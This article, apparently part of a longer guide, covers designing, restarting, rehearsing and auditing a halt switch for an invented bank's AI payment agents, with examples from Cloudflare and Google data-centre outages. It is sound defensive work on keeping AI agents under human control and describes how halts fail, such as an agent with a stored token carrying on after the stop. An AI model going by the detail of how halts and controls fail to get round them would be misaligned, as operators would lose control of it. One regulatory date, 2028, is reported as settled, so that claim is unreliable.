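The Cloudflare outage isn't a good argument against killswitches. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's blog post, notes that the killswitch involved had helped in earlier incidents. Systems will always behave unexpectedly at some point, and operators then need ways to change them while they are running.

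Cloudflare's response, set out in *Code Orange* (2025), was to release configuration changes in stages, with automatic checks and reversals, as it already did for software. A bank can't do this with the halt command. If a halt reached 5% of the invented bank's payment agents and then waited ten minutes, the other 95% could send out £11.4 million in that time. The bank should release changes to the halt software in stages, but let the halt command, which is always the same, reach every agent at once.

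In this outage and an earlier one in November 2025, Cloudflare's security controls kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems they depended on had also failed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* completion report, published in 2026, describes backup access to 18 key services. Cloudflare also changed its systems to keep using the last good configuration when a new one is unreadable. That would suit the invented bank's spending limits but not its halt flag, because the flag's last good value would nearly always be "running".

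### Restarting in stages

The invented bank's gateway can close in a second, but a safe restart may take most of a day. The table gives one procedure for the payment agents.

| Step | Move on when | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the cause | Staff can reproduce the fault in a test system, and the repair removes it | The fault reappears after the repair |
| 2. Reconcile unfinished work | Every job has a known status, or a named person is handling it outside the queue | The number of jobs doesn't match the snapshot |
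| 3. Issue new credentials | The new tokens work, and every receiving system refuses the old ones | Any system accepts an old token |
| 4. Allow reading only | The agents prepare 300 payments without sending them, and all 300 are correct | Any of the 300 is wrong |
| 5. Let two agents pay | They make 60 correct payments in 30 minutes | Any payment is wrong or duplicated, or an alarm has no explanation |
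| 6. Widen to ten agents, then forty | Each group works for an hour without an error | The same signs appear |

If staff cannot find the cause, they can return to the last versions of the model, instructions, tools and data that worked, and spend longer on the later steps. They should test the older versions before switching back to them, because Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing its new code.

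The second step should include work that people did during the halt. If clerks sent 200 urgent payments an hour for four hours, 800 of the invoices in the frozen queue are already paid. The agents could pay those invoices again, sending out another £4 million, unless staff close them first or the clerks' payments carried the same idempotency keys that the agents' would have.

The fourth step tests the agents on real invoices without risking any money. The gateway records each payment an agent asks to make, and software compares it with the invoice and the corrected supplier directory. By the rule of thumb used for setting triggers, the error rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 payments without an error, so the next steps also need limits.

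Each agent therefore makes only one payment a minute at first. At the average payment size, two agents send out £300,000 in 30 minutes, ten send out £750,000 in 15 minutes, and forty send out £1 million in five minutes. If staff check the payments at those intervals, the amount sent between checks stays within the bank's £1 million loss limit. After an hour without an error, the forty agents can return to six payments a minute each.

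The two agents should receive a random sample of invoices, plus extra invoices of the kind that went wrong. If staff give them only simple invoices from familiar suppliers, 60 correct payments prove little. The checks must also detect any error within the half hour. A supplier may take days to report a missing payment, whereas software can compare account numbers immediately.

When a payment goes wrong in the last two steps, one person should be able to return all the agents to read-only access. Two people must approve moving forward again, as with any restart of these agents. If the same error returns, staff should go back to finding the cause.

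After a global halt, the bank should first restart the agents that others depend on. Google did something similar after a power failure at one of its London data centres on 20 October 2026. Power returned to the computers at 8:20 a.m., but engineers held back services that would have made the storage recovery worse. Google Cloud began to let traffic back in at 11:45.

Clerks should continue to send urgent payments during the restart. The 6,000 waiting invoices would take two and a half hours to clear at 40 payments a minute, or ten hours at 10 payments a minute. The gateway should release the invoices with the earliest deadlines first.

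### Four kinds of rehearsal

The simplest rehearsal is a drill of each breaker. The invented bank could set up a dummy supplier with an account the bank owns. A test agent tries to send it five payments of £24,000 within a minute, and the per-agent breaker should refuse the fifth. For the objective-based breaker, testers hide the confirmation of one payment and check that the gateway puts the invoice on hold when a second agent tries to pay it. They should also run a set of genuine month-end payments to check that neither breaker trips. AWS recommends testing agent isolation, circuit breakers and evidence preservation every quarter.

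The bank next stops two payment agents while they are doing real work and checks what happens to their jobs, retries and helpers. Tests with dummy agents can miss problems caused by the months of old jobs and stored tokens that real agents have. Once this test succeeds, the bank can repeat it with ten agents and then with the whole payment line.

A full exercise stops all 400 agents, perhaps on a Sunday morning. Staff run the fallbacks for three hours and then restart the agents in stages. To test whether the deputy takes over, the organiser can tell one duty officer not to answer the phone. Sumeet Chabria, who heads the consultancy Thoughtlinks, told American Banker that a rehearsed plan should cover who has the authority, what the trigger and fallback are, and who informs the regulator and customers. Cloudflare prepared with small-team exercises before holding a drill for more than 200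 people on 7 April 2026.

The last rehearsal covers the loss of the halt service. Testers disconnect a gateway and confirm that it refuses payments within five seconds. They then switch off one of the three copies of the halt service and order a halt using the other two.

Testers should also assume that all three copies fail together, as the backup controls did in London. The data centre had two controllers to start its emergency generators, both running the same program. One of the two main power lines was disconnected for repairs but still live on the supplier's side. When the other line failed, both controllers detected voltage on the disconnected one, treated the building as powered and never started the generators. The batteries ran out within minutes. Staff first tried to switch the supply remotely, but the same control system blocked the attempt.

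Three copies of the halt service would likewise protect the invented bank against a broken server, but not against an error in their shared code. The bank needs a way to close each gateway without using that code, and its staff need to have practised it. Since the London outage, on-site staff have practised the updated emergency procedure twice in every shift.

### Live tests and simulation

"A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control," Chabria told American Banker. There is a good case for testing in production, on the systems that do the bank's real work. A simulation contains only what its designers know about, so it won't include a forgotten token or a program that somebody connected last week.

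But a switch that works live may still fail in a case that nobody has tried. Cloudflare had used its killswitch on live systems many times without triggering the error. Google tested its generators every quarter, but repairs after the test on 14 October 2026 had left the building on one power line, and the fault in the controllers appeared only in that condition.

A simulation can cover far more cases. The invented bank has 12 tools, and an agent might be in any of five states, such as waiting for approval or halfway through a payment, so there are 60 combinations to test. Testing all of them on real payments would be slow and risky. A simulation can also include a corrupt supplier directory, which nobody should create in the live system.

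Live tests cost money too. Suppose a full exercise has a one in ten chance of finding a fault that would add five minutes to a real halt, and the bank needs a global halt once every five years. Five minutes of payments to the wrong accounts costs £6 million, so the exercise is worth about £120,000 a year. That would justify a £30,000 exercise on a Sunday, but not a £200,000 halt on a working day. The probabilities are guesses, and the exercise is worth more if the fault would otherwise stay hidden for several years.

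Some faults appear only when the systems are busy. The bank can look for these by stopping two agents at month-end, which would cost about £1,000. A sensible programme would simulate every combination after each change, halt a small group of agents every month and hold a full exercise once a year. The bank should not run a live test while another safety control is out of service.

### What to measure

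The average stopping time can look acceptable even when one agent stops far too late. Suppose testers simulate the corrupt supplier directory for all forty payment agents. Thirty-nine stop after 20 seconds, but one has a stored token and carries on for ten minutes. The average is 34.5 seconds, well below the bank's 50-second limit. In a real fault, that one agent would have sent out £300,000, compared with £390,000 for the other 39 together. The bank should therefore also record the slowest time and which agent it belonged to.

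| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Result to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest and average stopping time | The start of the test fault, and the last payment in the payment system's records | The slowest is under 50 seconds |
| Agents' calls after the halt | The records of every receiving system | None accepted after the last lease ends |
| Duplicate payments | Payments compared with invoices after the restart | None, including invoices that clerks paid |
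| Time to restore service | Separate times for the first fallback payment, the return of all agents and the end of the backlog | Each within the limit the bank set for that service |

Refused calls are normal after a halt, so the second measure counts only calls that a system accepted. The bank should also record how long the duty officer took to answer and how many errors the fallback made, such as frauds that the fixed rules missed.

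### A record that an examiner could check

The Straits Times reported that, from 8 October 2028, Singapore's guidelines will call on financial firms to test and monitor their AI systems rigorously and keep people in control of them. Singapore's regulator has also proposed a framework for AI agents that covers which records a firm keeps for review, accountability and correcting errors. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that this framework isn't supervisory guidance.

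A useful test record would contain:

- the date, the type of test, and the versions of the gateway, halt service, models and instructions;
- a list of the agents that should have stopped, with the time of each one's last accepted call;
- the names of the people who ordered the halt and approved each step of the restart;
- the original logs from the payment system and other receiving systems, in storage that neither the agents nor the team under test can alter;
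- every failure, with the person responsible for the repair, a deadline and the result of a second test.

An examiner could then choose one agent from the bank's register and check its records from the test. If the list shows that the agent stopped after two seconds, the payment system's log should contain no payments from that agent after that point.

The record should include failed tests. If a file shows five years of drills without a problem, the drills were probably too easy. Google's report on the London outage is a good model for recording repairs. It gives a date for most of the work on the building's power supply and separates what staff have finished from what they expect to finish. Staff had corrected the controllers' settings by 26 October and expected to complete a full generator test on the repaired power lines by 17 November.
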